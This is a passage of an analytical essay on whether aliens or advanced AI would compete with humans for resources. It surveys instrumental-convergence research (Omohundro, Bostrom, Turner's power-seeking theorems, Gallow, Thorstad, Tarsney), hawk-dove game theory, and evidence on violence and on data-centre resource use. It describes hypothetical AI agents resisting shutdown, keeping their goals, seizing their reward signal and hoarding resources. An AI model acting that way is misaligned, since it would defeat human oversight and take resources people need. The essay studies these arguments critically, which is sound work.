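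In a 2012 thought experiment on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, two neighbouring civilisations start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians turn star systems into places where people lead happy lives, while the Locusts care only about expanding. The Locusts would perhaps not get very far ahead if the Eudaimonians could launch equally fast ships and build their happy societies after the expansion front had passed, because selection removes only those values that slow the colonists down.

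### Whether growth can last

Rapid expansion might also be unsustainable. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that aliens should have spread across the galaxy by now if they are common, yet we see none. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, trace the puzzle to an assumption about growth. In a 1975 paper that concluded we are alone, Michael Hart supposed that aliens would colonise the galaxy "as we have explored and colonized the Earth". They reply that human populations that grew exponentially often did so unsustainably, and that others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, didn't grow exponentially. Perhaps fast-growing civilisations collapse or slow down, and the survivors spread too slowly to have reached us.

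Predictions that aliens would compete with us for resources are right about exponential growth. A civilisation that used the power of one star and increased its use by 1% a year would need more than a trillion stars after 2,800 years. The Milky Way has only a few hundred billion, and light takes about 100,000 years to cross it.

But a civilisation doesn't need exponential growth to spread. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) objects that Haqq-Misra and Baum confuse population growth within a civilisation with the speed at which colonies spread. If each colony waited 10,000 years before sending ships to stars ten light years further on, at a tenth of the speed of light, the colonies would still cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, roughly 1% of the age of its disc. So the sustainability argument explains why we see no aliens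 only if every civilisation collapses early or stays at home. The argument does show that aliens wouldn't have to be starving to visit us. Those who had lasted long enough to reach us might have learned to live within their means, unlike Hawking's nomads.

Haqq-Misra and Baum accuse others of generalising from one species, but their own examples, including the population collapse on Easter Island, are also human. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) takes up their complaint that human history isn't a steady series of colonial expansions. It is reasonable to use these examples to show that expansion isn't inevitable, since one counterexample is enough for that, but using them to show that expansion usually fails would be mirror-imaging again.

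### Friendly, indifferent and hostile aliens

Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, collected the possible outcomes of contact instead of defending one. They gave no probabilities, and they warn that their long list of harmful outcomes doesn't make harm likely. Some of their scenarios can be set against the five steps that lead from a mind's having goals to its competing with us:

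| Scenario | How it fits the five steps |
|---|---|
| Aliens advise us on how to avoid a global catastrophe | Step 5 fails, because they care what happens to us |
| Contented aliens stay at home and never reply | Step 3 fails, because they need nothing that we use |
| A sustainable civilisation expands as fast as it can and consumes Earth's resources | All five steps hold |
| Aliens who value all lives equally destroy us to support more lives with the same resources | All five hold, although the aliens aren't selfish |
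| Aliens see how fast we are growing and strike before we become a threat | Outside the argument, because they act from fear for other civilisations |
| Visitors bring a disease or accidentally crush us | Outside the argument, because they want nothing from us |

Baum and colleagues call the aliens in the fourth row universalist, meaning that they value something equally wherever it occurs. A universalist who thought our sunlight could support more lives without us might harm us on principle, so kindness towards life in general doesn't guarantee step 5. This row is the most surprising because people usually associate universalism with peace.

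The case for steps 1 and 2 is fairly good for evolved minds. Anything that evolved and then built starships steers towards outcomes, so it has goals in the weak sense. Civilisations that spread between stars also need energy and material to do it, while those that stay at home may need only a limited amount. Step 3 is less certain, even for civilisations that spread. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so visitors could collect a great deal of solar energy before they needed any of the light that reaches Earth.

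At step 4, the visitors would probably be much stronger than us. People have had radio for little more than a century, so any civilisation that can cross interstellar space is likely to be far ahead. A fight would then take them little effort, though it would not necessarily be worthwhile. Step 5 has the least support. Hanson's colonists compete with one another for empty stars, and his model doesn't show how much speed they would lose by leaving one inhabited planet alone.

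## Whether almost any goal calls for more resources

Hanson's colonists expand because those who don't expand fall behind, so his prediction depends on a long history of competition, which a newly trained AI lacks. If the any-mind claim is right, the AI would still have a reason to seek resources (step 2), because its goals would require them however it came to have those goals.

### From a chess robot to a general thesis

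The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) made the argument in *The basic AI drives* with a deliberately harmless example, a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers take special precautions, he wrote, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". Nobody has to program these ambitions into the robot, because it can't win games while it is off and can look further ahead with more computing power. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on his website, he adds that the robot would benefit from money for chess books and tutors.

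The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the example into a general thesis. He started from the idea that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. An AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He thought aliens would be more like us, since an evolved creature would probably care about food, injury and its offspring. Because final goals could vary so much, he looked for things that would make success more likely for a wide range of goals and situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology, and resources.

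People pile up wealth far beyond what they need, largely for social reasons, but Bostrom argues that we can't infer from this that a mind with no society to impress would settle for a modest computer. With advanced technology, a mind could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, such as faster thinking, backup copies or defences. Expansion would also take little effort. Launching a single probe that copies itself at each star it reaches would be enough to gain a large part of the reachable universe, so expanding can be worthwhile even if each new star adds very little. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use the rest of the galaxy to work out better plans for the planet and to guard it.

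He also lists exceptions. An agent without efficient technology may use more resources to expand than it gains, and one that starts late may find that its rivals have already taken everything.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, formalized the argument in 2016. In their model, an agent divides its resources among regions of the world at each step, and its actions in one region can produce resources for the next step. Suppose the agent cares only about the north, while the south, where people live, holds 40 units of material that take 5 units to extract. If the agent has a use for the other 35 units in the north, it will take them, though it has nothing against the people in the south. The agent would leave the south alone only if extraction used more than it yielded, or if it cared enough about the south to give up the 35 units. The model supports step 2, but it assumes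 step 5, because the agent's indifference to the south is one of its premises.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached a similar conclusion in 2022 about agents that learn from rewards. They argued that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would try to take control of its reward signal. It could then always use a little more energy to protect the signal from interruption, so it would compete with people for finite resources.

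### How many goals favour keeping options open

A sceptic could suspect that the goals in these examples were chosen to support the argument. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to avoid this problem by proving a result about all goals at once.

They describe the world as a finite set of states, such as a robot's possible positions in a building. In each state the agent can take certain actions, which lead to other states either for certain or with fixed probabilities. A reward function, which represents the agent's goal, gives every state a number. The agent collects the reward of each state it passes through, but a reward that comes one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ near 1 is patient. An optimal agent chooses the actions that bring the highest total.

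A robot faces two doors. Door A leads to a single room, and door B leads to a hall with three rooms off it. The robot will stay for good in whichever room it picks, and it is patient enough that only that room's reward matters. Nobody knows its goal, so we treat the four rooms' rewards as independent draws from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties. Each room is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four are behind B, so B is the better door with probability 3/4. With 99 rooms behind B, the probability would be 99%.

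Turner and colleagues don't need the random draws, because they compare a goal with all its rearrangements. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 4, 2 and 0, can be distributed among the four rooms in 24 ways. The largest is behind A in 6 of them and behind B in 18. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" goals favour an action, they mean that in every set of rearrangements, at least as many favour it as favour the alternative.

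The proof pairs each goal that favours A with one that favours B. If A is best, swapping the rewards of room A and the first room behind B gives a goal for which B is best. When the best room is the second one behind B, the swap doesn't change which door is better, so some goals that favour B have no partner, and more goals favour B than A. The proof works in any world where the agent's possibilities after one action include a relabelled copy of its possibilities after another. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, later used several swaps at once. Room A can trade rewards with any of the three rooms behind B, so each goal that favours A has three partners that favour B, which again means that three-quarters of goals favour B.

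If room A stands for being switched off, the result is about survival. An agent that is off can't get to any other state, so for most goals a patient optimal agent avoids shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze, dying immediately would be best for perhaps only one goal in a million.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it roughly by the reward an optimal agent could get from a state, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the room behind A is worth 1/2 on average, and the best of the three rooms behind B is worth 3/4 on average. Power in this sense need not involve control over anybody.

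The theorem covers optimal agents in finite worlds, but trained systems are rarely optimal. It also gives little reason to expect an impatient agent to keep its options open. With γ = 0, the robot would look only one step ahead and compare room A with the hall, so with random rewards it would choose each door half the time. The proof also doesn't include other agents or a stock of resources to divide. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents", but they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes it away from others.

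### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any price

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that people who expect catastrophe slide between three claims about things like money and power:

- They would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue them.
- Those agents would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

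Bostrom infers that many agents will likely pursue resources because resources are useful for many goals, but the forecast of disaster also requires that they pursue them to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

The two doors show how much a price can matter. Suppose the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and going through door B costs the robot c. The chance that B is still the better choice is the chance that the best of three draws beats a fourth by more than c, which works out as

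3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

If choosing B carries a penalty of 0.1, 65% of random goals favour it. The share falls to about 50% at a penalty of 0.25 and 27% at 0.5. The extra options are as useful as before, but fewer agents would accept the penalty to get them. The penalty has to be something the agent itself minds, so harm to people would count only if the agent cared about them.

Thorstad also objects to the counting. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and if he could also blackmail or murder her, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime. That doesn't make him at all likely to commit one, because he couldn't easily have ended up with those values. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, writing that their count applies in the absence of other information and that designers usually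 try to specify good rewards. The remaining disagreement is about how close a real system's goals come to a random draw, which depends on its training.

Thorstad's Dreamland example replaces the state of being switched off with a large network of states. The agent can move freely among them but can never leave, and in each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If 97 sheep-counting rooms replaced room A, the method that produced the three-quarters figure would imply that 97% of goals favour door A. If that is right, we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If it is wrong because a clever agent would see that the sheep rooms are much alike, then we can't learn much about shutdown by counting it as a single room.

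It is surely wrong, and the Dreamland example seriously weakens arguments that rely on counting. The result depends on how finely the world is divided, and the theorem gives no rule for dividing it. But the example does less to weaken the original argument about resources, which relies on what resources are good for and doesn't require counting rooms. An agent in Dreamland has more states to visit but no more ability to affect anything outside, while an agent with more energy can do more of whatever it was trying to do.

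### What random goals would favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that the desires of a superintelligent agent, called Sia, are drawn at random from all possible desires. Gallow then asks which choices we should expect Sia to make, and finds support for only part of Bostrom's list.

In a single decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them protects its life or brings in resources, since Sia may also have desires about those things. With three or more acts to choose from, Sia is somewhat more likely to pick one that leaves less to chance. Suppose one act certainly leads to a particular future, while another could lead to any of four futures with equal probability. The value of the certain act is a single random draw, which may be very high. The value of the uncertain act is an average of four draws, so it is usually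 middling and seldom the best available. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources leaves less to chance. Better technology or reasoning may well leave more to chance, because Sia can't predict what it will do with them.

Sia also tends to favour acts that allow more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are five prizes and each is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, Sia waits on the first day with probability 4/5. This is the case of the two doors again, and on this point Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues.

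But keeping options open can mean risking death. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can choose a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If the game lasts at most ten rounds, ten of Sia's eleven possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so if Sia commits to a plan in advance, it will probably play.

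An agent with random desires does tend to favour keeping them. Suppose Sia can choose between two prizes now, or first accept a change of desires that will certainly make it choose the first prize. Sia keeps its desires in two of the three possible futures, and each future is equally likely to be the best by its present desires, so the chance that the best one involves keeping them is two in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, disputes even this item on Bostrom's list, arguing that rationality about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

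Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis has some truth to it but is mostly false. Even when a bias makes one choice more likely than another, that choice can still be unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to choose either. When a reader objected that more control over the future would be valuable to the vast majority of random goals, Gallow replied that it wasn't at all clear what random desires would favour in that decision.

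This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Gallow also proves that in a decision with n acts, Sia has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given one. With four acts, the minimum is 12.5%, and nobody should accept those odds if one of the four is seizing control. Random desires are therefore a poor basis for either alarm or comfort, and Gallow ends by asking for empirical work on what future AI systems will desire.

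### Too many obstacles to list

Heylighen thinks that only living things have goals of their own. His separate argument against instrumental convergence is that a single-minded maximiser couldn't think well enough to be dangerous. Chess, with about 30 possible moves in each of about 60 turns, has roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world has far more possibilities, so no mind can consider them all and pick the best. Researchers call this the frame problem. Evolved minds avoid it by having many values, which draw their attention to what matters.

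Heylighen applies this to an AI that makes paperclips and sets out to remove every obstacle. The obstacles would include hurricanes, rust, termites, sunspots, software bugs and nesting birds. If the AI replaced wooden beams with metal because of the termites, it would have to worry more about rust. He concludes that nothing could finish this task, however intelligent it was.

He is right about that, but an agent can gain from removing some obstacles without removing them all. Chess programs beat every human without examining 10⁸⁸ games. Uncertainty can even give an agent more reason to acquire resources. A family that can't foresee what will go wrong next year has more reason to keep savings, since money helps with both a broken boiler and a lost job. An AI that couldn't list its obstacles would likewise have a reason to hold spare energy and computing power.

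Heylighen's point about values deserves more weight. He thinks a mind with a single goal would be too rigid to cope with the world, and he makes a good case that intelligence needs a way to ignore most possibilities. But a filter that removes irrelevant plans won't necessarily remove harmful ones. In a language model, the filter comes from human writing, and he thinks such a model is extremely unlikely to suggest feeding people into a paperclip factory.

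### Coffee, milk and 32 paperclips

Melanie Mitchell makes a simpler objection, that a person fetching coffee doesn't first secure the world's resources. She also told Quanta Magazine that nobody worries that Sora, a program that generates videos, will grab resources to make sure it can finish a video. But Sora doesn't plan a series of actions in the world, so we can learn little from it about systems that do.

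The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the same errand to support the other side, pointing out that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Both are right about the errand, which requires the person to be alive, have some money and be able to get to the café. Gathering more than that would mostly waste time. Gallow imagines that Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would then be irrational, because it would delay the milk.

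Even a satiable goal, such as fetching coffee or milk, might not put a limit on step 2. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. It could use extra resources to keep checking and to build better instruments for checking. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would go on as long as checking added some and had no downside for it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's agent is in the same position once its reward signal is at the maximum, because it can still make an interruption a little less likely.

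Suppose the agent starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having failed, and each check, with any repairs, cuts that chance to a tenth. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.0009 and the second by 0.00009. If the agent values success at 1 and counts each check as a loss of one millionth, it will stop after three, because the fourth would add only 0.0000009. Bostrom's reply is therefore correct about an agent that weighs nothing against its goal, but even a tiny competing consideration can defeat it.

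The reply also assumes that any increase in the probability of success, however small, is a reason to act. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. On an ordinary understanding, counting 32 paperclips for the thousandth time no longer promotes the goal of making 32 paperclips.

A limited goal doesn't guarantee that an agent will want only limited resources, but it makes that easy to arrange. A deadline or a small dislike of effort would be enough, provided the agent really has it. An open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, is different. Every check would still have a downside, but so would stopping, because more material would always mean more paperclips.

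### When the thesis holds but predicts little

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend what is right in the thesis. He compares positions by how probable an agent could make each possible outcome from that position.

Suppose three outcomes are possible. Without extra fuel, an agent can give any one of them a probability of 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. With the fuel, it can give any one of them 90%, leaving 5% for each of the others. Whichever outcome it likes best, it does better with the fuel. Tarsney proves that when a position widens an agent's possibilities in every direction like this, every agent that maximises expected utility, and isn't indifferent between all outcomes, will prefer it. Such an agent would also give something up or take some risk to get there. The proof doesn't rely on counting goals,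 so Dreamland doesn't undermine it. Money, energy and computing power are the natural examples, though Tarsney admits that saying they help with every possible end is an idealisation.

Real choices rarely increase all of an agent's resources at once. Taking a job, for example, brings in money but uses up time. Tarsney shows that in such cases there may be no answer to which option gives more power. Suppose chance will decide among ten outcomes, and beforehand an agent can either rule out one, leaving nine with equal chances, or make one three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that likes nine of the outcomes and hates the tenth should rule out the tenth, which guarantees a good result, whereas making one of the good outcomes more likely gives only a 92% chance of one. An agent that wants only one outcome should make that one more likely, which gives it a 25% chance instead of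 11%.

He proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover every case and still predict what agents with unknown goals would choose. We would first need to know something about their goals, such as whether they are easy or hard to satisfy.

The thesis is much more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome almost for certain. Most maximisers would be tempted to seek such power unless they already expected to do very well or the attempt would set back their goals too much. If future AI agents live in a world like ours, where even the strongest have rivals and seeking power is risky, Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of little use for predicting what they will do. He adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

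Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each go along with any topping another suggested, so each has complete power over the topping. Power becomes at least partly a contest when they want different toppings and won't give way.

### Whose picture of an agent

Some versions of the argument include human details. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, spends money on books and tutors like a keen human student. The argument doesn't depend on these details, because more computing power would improve the robot's chess anyway. It also doesn't require the robot to have feelings, only reasons to acquire resources. Bostrom objects to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge like hunger. He points out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

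The argument does borrow its model of an agent from economics. This agent ranks every outcome on a single scale and always takes the option with the highest expected value. Omohundro expects AI systems to "approximate rational economic behavior". Tarsney makes the same assumption and calls it substantive. Some researchers argue that training will weed out systems that reason in any other way, because those systems would suffer avoidable losses, but Tarsney is sceptical. The assumption also tends to leave out agents that care about how they behave as well as what happens, such as one that simply dislikes seizing power.

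Economists use this agent as a simplified model of people and firms, but it doesn't describe people very well. For example, Thorstad leaves the bank alone, and Mitchell's coffee drinker comes straight back. A forecaster who expects an alien mind to maximise a single quantity is therefore filling a gap in the evidence with a familiar but idealised way of reasoning that few humans follow, rather than projecting human motives onto it. That is close enough to mirror-imaging that the forecast needs evidence about the particular mind.

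A modest version of step 2 doesn't depend on the economic agent. Anything that steers towards an outcome in the physical world uses matter and energy, and a reserve of both often helps. The claim that a mind would never have enough requires much more. The mind must have an open-ended goal, or no other aims to weigh against a limited one. It must also be patient, and further expansion must have very little downside for it. Engineers could build such a system, deliberately or by accident, but intelligence alone would not be a reason to expect these traits.

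## When needing the same resource leads to conflict

An agent with an open-ended goal would probably want some of the things that people use (step 3), but rivals for the same thing don't always fight over it. Two drivers who want the same parking space seldom fight, and animals that compete for a mate often settle it with a threat. Step 4, the claim that taking works better than sharing, trading or going elsewhere, depends on what a fight would do to each side as well as on how much each wants the resource.

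### Hawks and doves

Biologists study such conflicts with the hawk-dove game. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) analyses a version in which two animals of the same species compete for something worth V to whichever gets it, such as a nesting site. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A dove displays, but runs away if the other animal attacks. An injured animal loses C, measured in the same units as V (for animals, expected offspring).

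When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C, so on average each gets (V − C)/2. A hawk that meets a dove gets V, and the dove gets nothing. Two doves have equal chances of getting the prize, so each gets V/2 on average.

Suppose V is 4 and C is 10. Among doves, a lone hawk gets 4 from every meeting while the doves get 2 from each other, so hawks leave more offspring and spread. Among hawks, a lone dove gets 0 while the hawks lose 3 each time they meet, so doves spread. The mixture stops changing when both do equally well. If p is the share of hawks, that happens when

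p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2,

which gives p = V/C, or 40%. Hawks and doves then both average 1.2 per meeting. They would all do better if they all played dove and averaged 2, but a population of doves can't keep hawks out. If V is greater than C, the doves disappear and every meeting ends in a fight.

The 40% applies to a large population of equals under natural selection, which poorly describes a powerful AI facing humans. Suppose instead that one side is stronger and wins a fight with probability w. If both sides fight, the stronger one can expect wV − (1 − w)C. With the same V and C and a 95% chance of winning, the stronger side can expect 3.3 and the weaker side −9.3. The weaker side does best to run, so the stronger one takes the whole prize without a fight. C is unchanged, but the stronger side's expected share of it has fallen from 5 to 0.5.

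In this example, fighting is worthwhile for the stronger side whenever its chance of winning is above C/(V + C), or about 71%. Below that, the outcome depends a lot on what each side expects the other to do. At 60%, the stronger side would lose 1.6 on average by fighting, so it should retreat from a weaker opponent that always fights. Maynard Smith and Parker call this arrangement paradoxical and think it is unlikely in nature. In their analysis, unequal opponents usually use the inequality to settle the dispute, and serious fights break out when the two sides are badly informed about it. So a forecast that a superior AI wouldn't fight us is not necessarily good news, because we might have to give way.

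Equals can avoid fighting too, if they all follow a rule such as "the owner fights and the newcomer leaves". Each animal is the owner about half the time, so it averages 2 per meeting, as much as in a population of doves. But *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* (Grafen, 1987) showed that such rules tend to fail when they permanently leave some animals with nothing. C measures what an animal gives up by fighting and losing, compared with walking away. If an animal can breed only with a territory and will never find a vacant one, its C is close to zero, so it attacks even when it will probably lose. Grafen calls this the desperado effect. It doesn't arise among speckled wood butterflies, which compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor, because the patches come and go within hours and a loser soon finds another.

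Property law is a rule of this kind. An AI that wanted to keep running but expected its owners to delete it whatever it did would be a desperado. So would people whom machines had left with no way to make a living.

### Resources worth guarding

In *Human Territoriality* (1978), Rada Dyson-Hudson and Eric Alden Smith applied a second idea from animal research to people. According to the theory of economic defendability, a group defends a territory only if it gains more from exclusive use than it loses by guarding it. That is most likely where the resource is dense and predictable. *Pathways to social inequality* explains that such a resource occupies a small area, is easy to find and watch, and reliably yields enough to make up for the guarding.

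A band must patrol a longer border when its food is spread more thinly. Suppose a band needs 100 units of food. If the land yields 100 units per square kilometre, the band needs one square kilometre, and a circular territory of that size has a border of about 3.5 kilometres. If the land yields one unit per square kilometre, the band needs 100 square kilometres, and the border is about 35 kilometres, so the band has to patrol ten times as far for the same food.

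Dyson-Hudson and Smith compared Native American peoples of the Great Basin. The Western Shoshone lived largely on pine nuts and game that turned up in different places from year to year, and they didn't defend territories. The Owens Valley Paiute, who had dependable streams and denser plant foods, defended theirs. The archaeologist Curtis Marean uses the same theory to predict that conflict between groups rose once early humans began relying on dense and predictable foods.

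The theory has exceptions. Cashdan (1983), in *Territoriality Among Human Foragers*, compared four Bushman groups in southern Africa and found that the most territorial ones lived where resources were sparsest and most variable. People can control a territory by making visitors ask permission rather than by patrolling it, so guarding a large area may take them less effort than its size suggests.

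For AI, the theory suggests conflict over particular places more than over energy in general. A warehouse of chips connected to a large substation is about as dense and predictable as a resource can be. Nobody guards the sunlight over the open ocean, which is neither dense nor predictable.

### Violence and scarcity among people

If scarcity drives conflict, people should be more violent where resources are scarce. Allen, Bettinger and colleagues (2016) tested this on human skeletons in *Resource scarcity drives lethal aggression among prehistoric hunter-gatherers in central California*. In a database covering up to 5,000 years, 7.4% of the 6,278 burials that archaeologists had checked showed wounds from arrows or blades (10.7% of the men and 4.5% of the women). Allen and colleagues took the burials from the last 1,500 years before European contact, sorted them by the territories of 19 language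 groups, and compared each territory's rate of wounds with how much plant matter it grows.

Wounds from sharp weapons were more common where plants grew less (P = 0.0008), and differences in plant growth accounted for about 30% of the variation. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for each group's political complexity. Blows to the head, which people more often survived, showed no such relationship.

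Allen and colleagues caution that if people spread out until everyone got about the same amount of food, those in poor areas weren't necessarily hungrier. They would have needed larger territories with vaguer borders and known their neighbours less well, so some of the killing may have come from trespassing and misunderstanding. The study also uses satellite measurements of modern plant growth to estimate plant growth over the past 1,500 years.

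McCool, Vernon and colleagues (2022) complicate the result in *Subsistence strategy mediates ecological drivers of human violence*, which compares 53 populations around the world. Farmers were most violent in poor, patchy environments, as the scarcity theory predicts, while foragers were most violent in rich, uniform ones. McCool and colleagues suggest that farmers fight over goods they can store and turn into status, while foragers, who can't store much, fight directly over status, mates and alliances, which takes spare energy. The Californians were foragers, but they stored large quantities of acorns, so they may have had more in common with farmers. The two datasets also measure different things, since most of the farming data come from skeletal injuries and the foraging data come from recorded killings.

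In *US homicide rates increase when resources are scarce and unequally distributed*, some of the same researchers extend the farming pattern to an industrial society and argue that lethal violence can rise well before anybody's survival is at risk. A study of the ancient Nasca highlands in Peru, described by UC Santa Barbara, concluded that populations can also grow quickly in good climates until they run short of resources and fight. An AI that expanded during a boom in power generation could create scarcity in the same way.

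### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Researchers have long treated chimpanzees and bonobos, our two closest relatives, as a natural experiment in how food supply affects conflict. Chimpanzees live where food is patchy, and gangs of males kill members of neighbouring communities. Bonobos, on the other side of the Congo River, have larger and steadier food supplies, and neighbouring communities often feed and groom together. This contrast is consistent with the idea that plentiful food reduces conflict, but it doesn't prove it.

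The data on killing fit this less well. In *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014) pooled 426 years of observation from 18 chimpanzee communities and 92 years from four bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, 53 of them suspected, and one suspected killing by bonobos. Among chimpanzees, killing was more common in communities with more males and at higher population densities, which the researchers take as a sign of plentiful food. The effect of density is less certain, because it became hard to distinguish from zero when they added the suspected cases. In killings between communities, the attackers typically outnumbered the victims by eight to one. Wilson and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees kill rivals when they can do it at little risk, as the unequal version of the hawk-dove game predicts.

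The community that killed the most, at Ngogo in Uganda, lives in a very productive forest. Its males killed 21 neighbours, and the community's territory grew by 22%. According to Arizona State University's *Lethal aggression, territorial expansion in wild chimpanzees lead to more births* (2025), the females had 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after, and an infant's risk of dying before age three fell from 41% to 8%. Fruit in the old part of the territory didn't increase, which suggests the new land made the difference. With only one community, we can't rule out other causes. But if the researchers are right, well-fed animals can still gain a great deal by taking more land.

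Food may affect killing among chimpanzees and bonobos mainly by changing which animals are alone. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* points out that chimpanzees can travel in larger parties where food is steadier, so encounters between communities are more evenly matched. *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* describes a theory that steady food lets female bonobos stay together and form coalitions against aggressive males.

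Bonobos have also turned out to be less gentle than their reputation. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 zoo groups and found no overall difference in aggression between the species. Zoos feed both, so this could even support the food theory. The study also measured everyday aggression within groups, which is weak evidence about killing neighbours. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes four females and a male from one community attacking a mother from another in 2024, in a tree full of fruit. Her infant ended up with the attackers' community and died the next day, apparently as a by-product of the attack. Friendly encounters between bonobo communities are more frequent when food is abundant, but this attack happened at a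 rich, concentrated source of it.

A resource can also be both scarce and concentrated. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* reports a killing in a dry part of Tanzania during a season when food was scarce and what remained grew mostly in strips of forest along rivers. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* describes the first recorded lethal attacks by chimpanzees on another ape species. The chimpanzees considerably outnumbered the gorillas and killed only infants.

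Evidence from humans and apes weakly supports the idea that scarcity by itself causes violence. An imbalance of strength seems to matter at least as much. That explanation is also easier to apply to AI, because it doesn't rely on hunger or jealousy.

### What AI and people both need

The overlap between human needs and those of an AI is partial.

| Resource | What people use it for | What AI systems use it for |
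|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Homes, hospitals, industry | Running and cooling chips |
| Fresh water | Drinking, washing, growing food | Cooling, for which there are substitutes |
| Land | Homes, farms | Data centres and power plants |
| Advanced chips | Phones, cars, medical equipment | All their computation |
| Food, oxygen, mild weather | Staying alive | Nothing directly, and oxygen corrodes metal |

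A machine that needed no air or crops, as in the last row, wouldn't compete with us for them, but it would also have no reason of its own to protect them.

The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of global consumption, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. Only part of this electricity runs AI, since data centres also handle email, video and banking. The 2024 figure averages 47 gigawatts, less than a third of a millionth of the sunlight that falls on Earth. If use kept growing at the projected rate of about 15% a year, data centres would need all of that sunlight after about 110 years, though nobody expects growth to continue that long.

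American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, or about as much as 600,000 people would use at home at 300 litres a day each. The power stations that supplied the data centres consumed roughly another 800 billion litres. Operators can cool their machines with much less water by using more electricity, so water is a less fundamental need for AI than for people.

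Data centres take up little land. Meta's very large site in Louisiana covers about nine square kilometres. Generating their power takes far more land. Solar farms deliver an average of 5 to 10 watts per square metre of ground, so producing 47 gigawatts would take about 5,000 to 9,000 square kilometres of them, which is still less than a thousandth of the world's cropland.

AI has not caused a global shortage of energy, water or land, but it has caused local ones. In Ireland, data centres used 21% of metered electricity in 2023, while all urban homes used 18%. The independent monitor of PJM, the largest American grid operator, calculated that demand from data centres added about $9.3 billion to what customers would pay for generating capacity in 2025–26. Towns and farmers also object when a data centre draws on the aquifer they use.

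People are on both sides of these disputes. A company that wants power for its servers bids against households and factories, some of which buy its services. The AI systems don't own the electricity or make the bids. For the most specialised chips, AI companies compete mainly with each other. If AI systems acted for themselves, they would probably also compete mainly with each other for these chips, because their needs are more like each other's than like ours. But humans own the chips now, so an AI that wanted more of them would have to deal with us first.

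### Trade

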